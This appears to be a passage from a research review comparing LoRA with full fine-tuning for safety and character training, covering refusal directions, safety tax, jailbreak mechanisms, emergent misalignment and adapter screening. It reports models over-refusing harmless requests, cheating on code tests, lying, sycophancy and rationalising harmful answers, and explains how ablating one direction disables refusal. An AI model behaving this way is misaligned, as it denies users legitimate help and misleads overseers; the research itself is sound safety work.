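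Verma thinks this explains a large loss of ability. When the 14B model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it scored 45.8 per cent on AIME competition problems before reinforcement learning on mathematics with full fine-tuning, and 22.2 per cent afterwards. A 14B model trained with LoRA scored 46.7 per cent, about the same as before training. The drop under full fine-tuning is far larger than the variation between seeds. But the LoRA model had again trained for only half as many steps, and nobody has shown that the embedding and output layers were responsible. Copying the original versions of these two layers back into the damaged model would test this, as would repeating the full fine-tuning run with both layers frozen.

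Yang and colleagues offer stronger evidence that location matters. To first order, a training step on new data changes the loss on old data by

−η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

which is the dot product from the comparison of attention and MLP adapters, now taken between old and new data. If a weight's contribution to it is negative, updating that weight makes the model worse on the old data. Between half and three quarters of the weights were usually of this kind. Yang's method freezes them and updates the rest. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned 168 new answers but forgot none, compared with 188 under full fine-tuning and 176 under LoRA.

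LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, even though it trained well under 1 per cent as many weights as the model contains. Freezing roughly half of the model's weights prevented forgetting altogether when the weights were chosen by the right rule. However, that rule needs gradients from the old data, and a developer rarely has a list of everything a model should remember. The researchers also measured forgetting on the same questions that the method had protected.

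### Which features each method learns

Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same score, they may rely on different features of the data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICLR paper, describes a simplicity bias in full fine-tuning, which favours simple features whatever the task, and a similarity bias in LoRA, which favours features that were already common in the pretraining data.

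If every positive review in a set of product reviews ended with the same rare symbol, a model could learn to identify positive reviews by the symbol, which is simple, or by their tone, which it can already judge from pretraining. On this account, full fine-tuning would lean towards the symbol and LoRA towards the tone. Reusing existing features should also require changing the model less, which may be one reason LoRA forgets less in some settings. That link is a guess, since the result concerns what a model learns and not what it loses.

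Relying on existing features is not always safer. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a hidden preference through training data that does not openly express it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA transferred such preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning. In one setting, with the learning rate tuned at every rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily up to rank 256, while full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference.

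## Teaching refusal with low-rank updates

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, named this cost after measuring it in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Let J be a model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop

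J(θ₀) − J(θ)

if this is positive, and as zero otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for any loss of general ability and treats it as another name for the older "alignment tax".

Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal, a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests. Every answer begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on this dataset for five passes. For comparison, they also trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, whose answers contain long and varied reasoning about the request.

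| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal cost the model more accuracy than reasoning training had added. SafeChain cost much less but left the model far less safe.

### How many directions refusal takes

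The idea that low-rank training could avoid this cost comes from research on activations. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper, averaged activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference. If r̂ is this difference scaled to length 1, replacing each activation h with

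h − (r̂·h) r̂

removes everything along that direction. Chat models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and this edit effectively disabled their refusals. Adding the difference to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions.

A direction in the activations is not the same thing as the rank of a weight change, but a rank-one change can make use of such a direction. It turns a layer's output Wx into

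Wx + u(v·x)

If v responds to harmful requests and u points along the refusal direction, the rank-one update uvᵀ pushes the model towards refusing only when a request looks harmful. This works only if the model already represents harmfulness in a form that a single vector can detect.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later research that found whole cones of directions, any of which can control refusal, and evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these two signals to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. An attack that reworded the request did the reverse, and one that hid the request in code suppressed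 both. An adapter that strengthens refusal only when the model detects harm may therefore fail against attacks that hide the harm.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing because a request is unsafe or too vague. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. One direction may be enough to change how often a model refuses, even if the style of its refusals depends on several.

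A safety update can also be small without having low rank. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched base models for small sets of MLP neurons that produce refusals on their own, counting each row of an MLP matrix as a neuron. In Llama-3-8B, they found such a set containing 0.74 per cent of the neurons. The model refused every harmful request in a test set when all other MLP neurons were switched off, and none when only the selected neurons were switched off. The intact base model refused 48 per cent. The test contained only harmful requests, so a set that made the model refuse everything would also have passed. Independent searches found sets that overlapped by only 26 per cent, which suggests that the model can produce refusals in several ways.

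When Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to one such set of neurons, their models kept 99.58 per cent of their original abilities on average. If the selected neurons were spread evenly, about 106 of the 14,336 rows in each up-projection matrix would change, so the update could have a rank as high as 106. The benefit may therefore come from limiting which weights change, and may not require a very low rank.

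### Rank one on three reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested low rank directly by training three reasoning models on DirectRefusal, two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes, and LoRA ran for ten, at rank 1 and with adapters only on the MLP layers. After each pass, they measured safety on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with another model as the judge. They measured reasoning on AIME 2024, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems, sampling eight answers per question.

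Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but considerably worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model did slightly worse on programming and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests.

In the 14B model, the changes from full fine-tuning had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They were far less concentrated than a rank-one adapter but far more concentrated than random noise, which would have a stable rank of about 2,000 in a matrix the shape of one of this model's up-projections. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that many of the directions in these changes have nothing to do with refusal and interfere with reasoning.

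They then looked for the smallest adapter that still worked on the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on the science questions. Adding adapters to the attention layers made little difference. Within each MLP block, adapting only the up-projection (one of the two matrices that widen the layer's input) worked about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on programming. Adapting only the gate projection or only the down-projection worked less well.

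Adapters on only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 did as well as adapters on all layers on AIME and science, and slightly worse on programming. Adapters on blocks of 16 earlier or later layers gave clearly worse trade-offs. The adapter on layers 17 to 32 had only about 300,000 weights, so at two bits per weight it could store about 600,000 bits. That is plenty for learning to respond to harmful requests with one fixed sentence and a short refusal.

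### A linear model of forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain these results with a linear regression model that they can solve exactly. A task consists of inputs x and a target matrix Θ. Each input contains a signal of strength s along certain directions and noise of strength σ along all the others, and the correct output depends only on the signal. The expected loss of a model with weights W is

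L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²

where P keeps only the signal directions and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The first term penalises wrong responses to the signal, and the second penalises any response to noise.

The theory represents reasoning as an old task and refusal as a new one. Their signals lie along perpendicular directions, and the noise in each task is much weaker than the signal in the other. A model that always outputs zero has the same loss C on both tasks. Training starts at Θ_old, which solves the old task perfectly.

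Full fine-tuning forgets the old task because new-task inputs contain a little noise along the old task's directions, and the starting model responds to it. Removing that response lowers the new-task loss, so training ends at Θ_new with nothing left of Θ_old. The old-task loss is then at least C.

LoRA can change only r directions. Let r_new be the rank of Θ_new, and let ρ_new and ρ_old be the stable ranks of the two targets. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that

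new-task loss ≥ C·(1 − r/ρ_new)

so an adapter with too low a rank cannot learn the new task. If r is at least r_new, and no needed part of Θ_new is too weak compared with Θ_old, they also prove that

old-task loss ≤ C·(r − r_new)/ρ_old + a small term

Training uses any spare rank in the adapter to remove parts of the old solution, because each removal still slightly lowers the loss on the new task. Each removal does less damage if the old solution is spread over many directions.

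Suppose s = 1 and σ = 0.1 for both tasks. Θ_old has ten singular values of 1, and Θ_new has two, 3 and 1. Both matrices have a squared norm of 10, so C = 10. These are the losses at the end of training:

| Training | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.10 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LoRA, rank 3 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| LoRA, rank 5 | 0.07 | 3.10 |
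| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 10.10 |

Rank 2 is the right choice because the third direction lowers the new-task loss by only 0.01 but raises the old-task loss by 1. If the old solution instead had the same squared norm spread over 100 equal singular values, rank 3 would raise the old-task loss only from 0.10 to 0.20.

The result for full fine-tuning depends on training to convergence. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent reduces the error on the new signal by 20 per cent but weakens the response along the old directions by only 0.2 per cent. After 20 steps, the new-task loss is 0.09 and the old-task loss is 0.11, about as good as LoRA at the ideal rank. After 1,000 steps, the old-task loss has risen to 7.6. Stopping early therefore protects the old task about as well as choosing the right rank does. The theory does not show whether a real five-pass run is closer to early stopping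 or to convergence.

Nobody has measured ρ_new for refusal or ρ_old for reasoning either. The stable ranks of 40 to 100 cannot replace these measurements because they describe the full update. In the theory, that update is Θ_new − Θ_old, which combines what the model learned with what it lost.

### Refusal training on chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training on ordinary chat models. For SFT, they used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and for DPO, they used pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They trained the LoRA models only on this safety data. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 general examples, a common way to protect other abilities. The attack figures below give the share of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark that produced an unsafe answer. MATH-500 contains competition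 problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 71.2% | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| SFT, full | 0.05% | 60.4% | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| SFT, full, general data added | 16.25% | 61.4% | 15.30% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
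| SFT, LoRA | 7.80% | 70.2% | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
| DPO, full | 15.95% | 66.4% | 6.45% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| DPO, full, general data added | 29.95% | 69.2% | 21.15% | 47.4% | 55.0% |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.40% | 71.6% | 11.15% | 46.2% | 54.4% |

On Qwen, SFT with LoRA was safer and better at mathematics than three of the four full fine-tuning runs. Only full SFT on safety data alone was safer, but it lowered the model's MATH-500 score by almost 11 points. Similarly, on Qwen2.5-14B, full SFT cut the attack success rate from 29.55 to 0.10 per cent but lowered the MATH-500 score from 74.8 to 59.4, while LoRA had an attack success rate of 6.10 per cent and a MATH-500 score of 71.0.

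With DPO, the LoRA models stayed less safe than models fully fine-tuned on the same pairs. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Two 300-token answers for each of 4,000 prompts would supply about 2.4 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter on all layers of an 8B model should hold about 40 million. The DPO runs made only one pass over the data, so LoRA's slow start matters more. The learning rate of 0.00001 may also have been too low. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used ten times that rate for refusal SFT with LoRA. A longer run or a higher rate would show whether LoRA can catch up in DPO. Few groups have made this comparison. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a planned test of full fine-tuning in safety DPO failed for lack of memory.

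Mou and colleagues also simulated a developer who discovers new attacks over time. They divided their 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained a new LoRA patch for each group in turn. On Llama, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.30 per cent to 10.80, 5.75 and finally 1.50 per cent, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.7. After three rounds of full fine-tuning, 8.65 per cent of attacks still succeeded and the MMLU score was 44.7.

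The patching experiment doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, because the LoRA patches used SFT and the full fine-tuning rounds used DPO. In the single-round tests, SFT made models much safer than DPO did. The attacks also came from a fixed list, whereas real attackers would adapt to each patch.

### Does the update avoid the old directions?

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to orthogonality. Let V₀ hold the main input directions of the original matrix W₀, and V_Δ those of the update ΔW. If

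V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

then an input along the old directions barely activates the update, and an input along the new directions barely activates W₀. The researchers compared the top eight directions in every matrix and looked at the largest overlaps. These were usually below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

An overlap below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Comparing eight directions with eight in each of Llama's 224 attention and MLP matrices gives about 14,000 cosines, and the largest would be around 0.06 if LoRA's directions were random. The large overlap under full fine-tuning is more informative. W₀ also has thousands of weaker directions, which together cover nearly the whole input space, so an update that avoids the top eight can still disturb many others.

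Low overlap can even accompany damage, as with the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting. How strongly ordinary inputs activate the update matters more. Mou and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing the models' internal states before and after training. SFT with LoRA shifted these states less than full fine-tuning did on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreaks, even though LoRA changed the weights more in most layers.

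Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to improve their adapters by removing any overlap with the top 64 directions of each original matrix. This reduced safety, so they scaled up the remaining update to compensate. The trade-off between safety and performance then improved modestly on AIME, science and one programming test, but worsened slightly on the other programming test. Orthogonality to those directions may help a little, but this experiment provides no evidence that it explains most of LoRA's advantage.

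### Lost ability or refusal?

A model that refuses a mathematics problem gets no credit for it, even if it could have solved it. Some of the collapsed scores almost certainly reflect such refusals. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives about 25 per cent, but Llama scored 9.3 after full SFT. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter. If Llama was still right 54.5 per cent of the time when it began with a letter, it did so on only about 17 per cent of the questions. After full DPO, it scored 11.8 on MMLU but the same on MATH-500 as before, which would be odd if it had lost its general knowledge. When the researchers inspected answers, they found that models fully fine-tuned on safety data alone often refused harmless instructions.

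Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe a similar problem with their programming tests. The standard software begins each answer with a line introducing a Python solution, which pushes the model to write code. They removed this line partly because it helped the fully fine-tuned model, which often refuses without it. Their scores fairly measure what a user would get, but understate what the model can do when made to answer.

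Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured over-refusal directly. They fully fine-tuned a 7B reasoning model on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share the model did not refuse fell from 100 to 49.8 per cent, and many answers repeated stock phrases from the training data. Xie and colleagues think this repetition also explains why the trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems shared so few words with the original model's.

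Over-refusal does not explain every loss. Adding 12,000 general examples should have reduced refusals in Mou's Qwen model, yet its MATH-500 score rose only from 60.4 to 61.4. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training answers and the model's own way of writing, so they had the model rewrite the refusals in its own words. Full fine-tuning on the rewritten refusals gave a reasoning accuracy of 48.7 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for the originals, while average safety was 96.3 per cent instead of 99.5. Rewriting the refusals therefore removed most of the safety tax without restricting the rank of the update.

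The number of examples also matters. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the model's average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent. In a separate test, increasing the number of refusals from 100 to 600 reduced reasoning accuracy from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. Much of the lost accuracy may come from continued training on nearly identical refusals long after the model has learned to refuse, and LoRA may help partly by slowing this down.

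LoRA can also preserve reasoning because the model has learned nothing from the training. When Xie and colleagues trained on the original refusals with QLoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001, reasoning stayed at 58.0 per cent and safety at 38.3 per cent. The three scores averaged in the safety figure all matched the untrained model's to the decimal. With the rewritten refusals and the same settings, safety reached 98.7 per cent and reasoning 59.2 per cent.

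Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues report how often their LoRA models refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

### Learning rates and the small-model exception

Neither study reports a learning-rate sweep for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, which is normal for full fine-tuning of a Qwen model but about a tenth of the usual rate for LoRA. Smaller effective steps could therefore explain part of LoRA's advantage, as they could in several earlier comparisons of forgetting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the fully fine-tuned model after every pass through the data, but even the first checkpoint came after training on the entire dataset.

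Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, which matches the usual tenfold ratio. They report in a footnote that high rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning and low rates made LoRA learn slowly, so they evidently did some informal tuning. This makes their choice of learning rates fairer, although fewer passes over the data or a still lower rate might have helped full fine-tuning.

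The two studies seem to disagree about chat models. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They argue that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so uses fewer directions, which leaves less room for spare rank. But Mou and colleagues found a clear advantage for LoRA on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Both results are consistent with the theory if the ability being tested matters more than the type of model. Mou's tests included competition mathematics and programming, whereas the 1.5B model was evaluated on short language-understanding tests. Model size is an equally plausible explanation for the difference, and the two studies also used different refusal data and learning rates.

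Their findings on rank are harder to reconcile. In the theory, too low a rank limits what the model learns about safety, and too high a rank damages its other abilities. Mou and colleagues saw slight effects in the opposite direction. Very low ranks tended to reduce general performance more, and very high ranks weakened the gain in safety. On the 14B model they got the best results at rank 16, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only rank 1 on a reasoning model of the same size. The jailbreak data covers 15 kinds of attack and has varied answers, so learning it may require more directions than learning DirectRefusal's single repeated thought. Training one model on both datasets at several ranks would test this.

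## Behaviours other than refusal

A model needs to refuse only when a request looks harmful, but traits such as honesty, flattery and caution can affect every answer. It therefore matters how far these traits spread beyond the examples used to train them.

### Character training

Character training gives a model a consistent set of traits from a written description, or constitution. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method. They gave 11 personas, including sarcastic, sycophantic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each persona's constitution has about ten first-person statements.

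Training has two stages, both with rank-64 adapters. In the first, a larger model answers prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. In the second, the small model generates 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them for one pass.

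To test whether a persona was more than role-play, the researchers gave models 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any act, and had a classifier guess the persona from each answer. On average, trained personas held up better against these instructions than personas created with a system prompt or by steering activations. In another test, the original model gave the first answer and the trained model gave the follow-up. The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 after the first training stage alone.

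Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with the malicious persona. This mostly holds, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 per cent with both benign personas they tested. That drop is well outside the margin of error. They tried only rank 64, so a much smaller adapter might also have worked.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose a trait with an exact definition. A misaligned AI that dislikes gambling with resources might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. They gave the model a target utility of −e^(−0.01x) for x dollars. To such an agent, a coin flip for $100 is worth

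−100 · ln(0.5·e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ $38

so it should prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a certain $5.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters on four models with 9 to 31 billion weights, using 960 open-ended prompts about decisions. Each model answered the prompts, and a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt scored every token. The training prompts never used the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. The researchers also varied that format, such as by having the model act through a tool call. On these variations, the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90 and 95 per cent of cases when trained with the best of 12 constitutions, compared with 46 to 57 per cent when trained directly on the menus. For the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Picking the best of 12 constitutions also makes character training look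 somewhat better than it is.

As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The largest Gemma model also learned to be cautious, but because it answered without calculating, it was too cautious on every gamble close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent.

### Pressure, long tasks and missing skills

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained character persists when later training works against it. They taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, using rank-32 adapters throughout. Three rules concerned harm, honesty and not gaming evaluations, and the other two were easily measured preferences for certain cheeses and for America. Training combined synthetic documents about the rules, supervised answers and 60 steps of GRPO with another model as judge.

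The models almost always followed the two preferences afterwards, but the safety rules had less consistent effects. The models exploited fewer loopholes in short text tasks, but they cheated about as often as before on software tasks that they could pass only by cheating. In simulated workplace dilemmas, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. In the setting that rewarded harmful answers, the character-trained models gave them to 60 per cent of test requests halfway through, compared with 82 per cent for the original model, but the rates were about the same by the end. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original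 model. In the setting that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models learned to cheat on code but still exploited loopholes in short text tasks about half as often as the original model. The study did not test full fine-tuning, which might have made the character more or less durable.

These tests provide little evidence about long agentic tasks. The tool-call test by Dhoot and colleagues involves a single decision, and the coding tasks take several turns. An agent that works for hours has a context full of its own earlier actions, and a trait that persists after one follow-up question may not persist in such a context. The tests also applied pressure in a few fixed forms, such as eight instructions to break character, so resistance to unfamiliar pressure is largely untested.

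Most of these traits also required little new knowledge. The risk-averse models could already behave as intended when prompted with the constitution, so training only had to make the behaviour permanent. Other traits require more. For example, a model must be able to recognise subtle errors in a medical plan before it can point them out. The evidence on capacity suggests that such a trait could need a much larger adapter, but none of these studies tried one.

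### Sycophancy and honesty

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared LoRA at ranks 1 to 256 with full fine-tuning on two bad traits, sycophancy and unsafe advice. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, usually on 2,048 examples from one subject, and tested them on other subjects.

Sycophancy spread almost completely. Models that learned to agree with false legal claims agreed about as often with false claims about finance or sport. Unsafe advice spread less, but predictably. If p is the share of unsafe answers in the training subject and q the share in another subject, the results roughly follow

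Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and b measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. Rank made little difference. On the 14B model, b differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Lower learning rates and shorter training mostly reduced the spread by teaching less of the behaviour in the first place.

The choice of layers mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on medical advice and tested them on home repairs, b was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. If a is −1 in both cases and 90 per cent of the medical answers are unsafe, the formula gives 42 per cent unsafe repair advice for the first three layers and 30 per cent for the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

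*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Models trained in one subject to be sycophantic or to fabricate showed those characters strongly in other subjects, while an "evil" character was weaker. Both studies trained sycophancy into models. Training it out may generalize less easily, because a model has to know the right answer to correct a user.

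Khursheed and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether models state things they do not believe. Lying fell after the first two stages of character training but returned close to its original level after the third. Later training that rewarded harmful answers increased lying in the original model but barely increased it in the character-trained models. The character training therefore had some lasting effect on honesty, although each constitution had only one training run.

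### Emergent misalignment at rank 1

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many topics that results from training on bad data in a narrow domain. In the best-known case, models trained on code with hidden security flaws then endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this on Qwen2.5-14B with about 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and used a judge model to count the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

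A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of this model has at most about 19,000 weights. At two bits per weight, it could store less than 5 kilobytes, which is far too little for a catalogue of bad answers. But it can push nearly every answer in the same direction if its update responds to nearly every prompt, not just to harmful requests. The experiment also multiplied this update, BA, by 256, while many LoRA runs multiply it by 2.

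Small updates can therefore have wide effects, and they can weaken safety training as well as strengthen it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found wide effects in both directions with rank-32 adapters on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They combined three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing, to make 12 datasets of 4,100 training prompts each. Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. Training on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets then brought misalignment close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it.

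Such repairs can look better than they are. Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on 40 examples of good financial advice, which seemed to fix it and protect it against further bad data. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

In one setting, low rank made misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and measured misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

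| Weights trained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All (full fine-tuning) | 0.3% |

At every rank, about 2 per cent or less of the 7B and 14B models' answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice still made about 22 per cent of the 32B model's answers misaligned. The effect of rank therefore depends on the data and the model, which may be why Mukherjee's team saw so little effect. Subliminal learning was also strongest at rank 1 in one setting.

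Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too few degrees of freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a "bad character" direction that the model already has. In support, they found that rank-1 training moved activations towards this direction, higher-rank training did so less, and full fine-tuning moved them away. But the adapter is unlikely to lack storage, since a rank-1 adapter on all layers of this model has about 8 million weights and could hold about 17 million bits. If the code examples average 300 tokens, they supply at most about 2 million bits. Strengthening an existing direction may instead be the quickest way for a rank-1 adapter to lower the loss.

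### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

If a behaviour leaves a recognisable pattern in an adapter's weights, a developer could screen adapters without running the model. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested this with 38 adapters for a 3B Llama model, most of them at rank 8 on two attention matrices per layer. Ten came from ordinary supervised training, eight from DPO that made the model less harmless, and six from DPO that made it less helpful. Another ten were made by writing activation directions directly into the weights, and four came from a pilot study.

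Paul described each adapter by the size and spread of its singular values and by how closely its singular vectors matched those of an average ordinary adapter. Using these measurements, a simple classifier perfectly separated every pair of the main groups. The directions of the singular vectors were the most informative, while the size of the singular values mainly reflected the length of training.

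Models with "less harmless" adapters complied with 26.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2 per cent for those with ordinary adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly reflects which group an adapter belonged to, rather than an ability to forecast harm. The classifier may have detected the training method, because every ordinary adapter came from supervised training and every "less harmless" one from DPO.

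Separating the two DPO groups avoids that problem, but the adapters in the test set had probably learned from the same examples as the adapters used to fit the classifier, because all of them used the same random seed and only 200 training examples. A classifier fitted to DPO adapters failed on the ten adapters built without training, scoring every one as healthier than any DPO adapter. However, those ten adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they are a poor guide to how the classifier would handle other methods that work.

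Paul preregistered the hypotheses and reports two deviations from the plan. One hypothesis, about distance from the average ordinary adapter, went untested because the software produced an empty file. The safety judge was a 1B model instead of the planned 8B one, and it labelled the gibberish unsafe. These labels met the plan's criterion for confirming the hypothesis that those adapters increase harmful compliance, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. Paul excluded those adapters from the main correlation; including them would have raised it to 0.84.

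### Three or four directions in DPO adapters

Basu (2026), in *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, used DPO to train rank-128 adapters on four small research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The adapters could use up to 128 directions, but their average stable rank, a measure of how many directions they mainly used, was about 3.6 and barely changed with model size.

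Every run used the same 2,000 preference pairs, 800 steps and learning rate of 0.000005. Different data or longer training might produce a different result. The learning rate is low for LoRA, so the adapters may have been at an early stage of training, before weaker directions had grown. Basu saved no intermediate checkpoints to check this against. Adapters trained only to imitate the preferred answers had similarly low stable ranks, so the pattern is not specific to preference training.

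Stable rank was also almost unrelated to how well the adapters separated preferred answers from rejected ones, although five checkpoints are too few to rule out a link. As with effective rank, a low stable rank does not show that a smaller adapter would do as well. Training at rank 4 on the same pairs would test this directly.

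## Should behaviour training be kept separate from capability training?

Some researchers argue that developers should train behaviours such as refusal in a small adapter of their own, apart from the training that teaches new knowledge and skills. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Many changes in behaviour need only a few directions in the weights.
2. New knowledge and skills need many directions.
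3. Restricting a behaviour update to a few directions protects the abilities the model already has.
4. Developers can measure, compare, replace or remove a separate adapter.

Mou and colleagues, whose refusal adapters a developer can plug in as patches, come closest to making the whole argument for separation. In the Apple paper *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from convenience, because a developer can respond to a new attack without retraining and redeploying the whole model if safety has its own weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman claim less, limiting their low-rank result to the safety training of reasoning models and writing that LoRA's advantage is weaker in other settings.

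### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. This "superficial alignment hypothesis" is the best-known statement of the view that behaviour is a thin layer over pretraining. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases.

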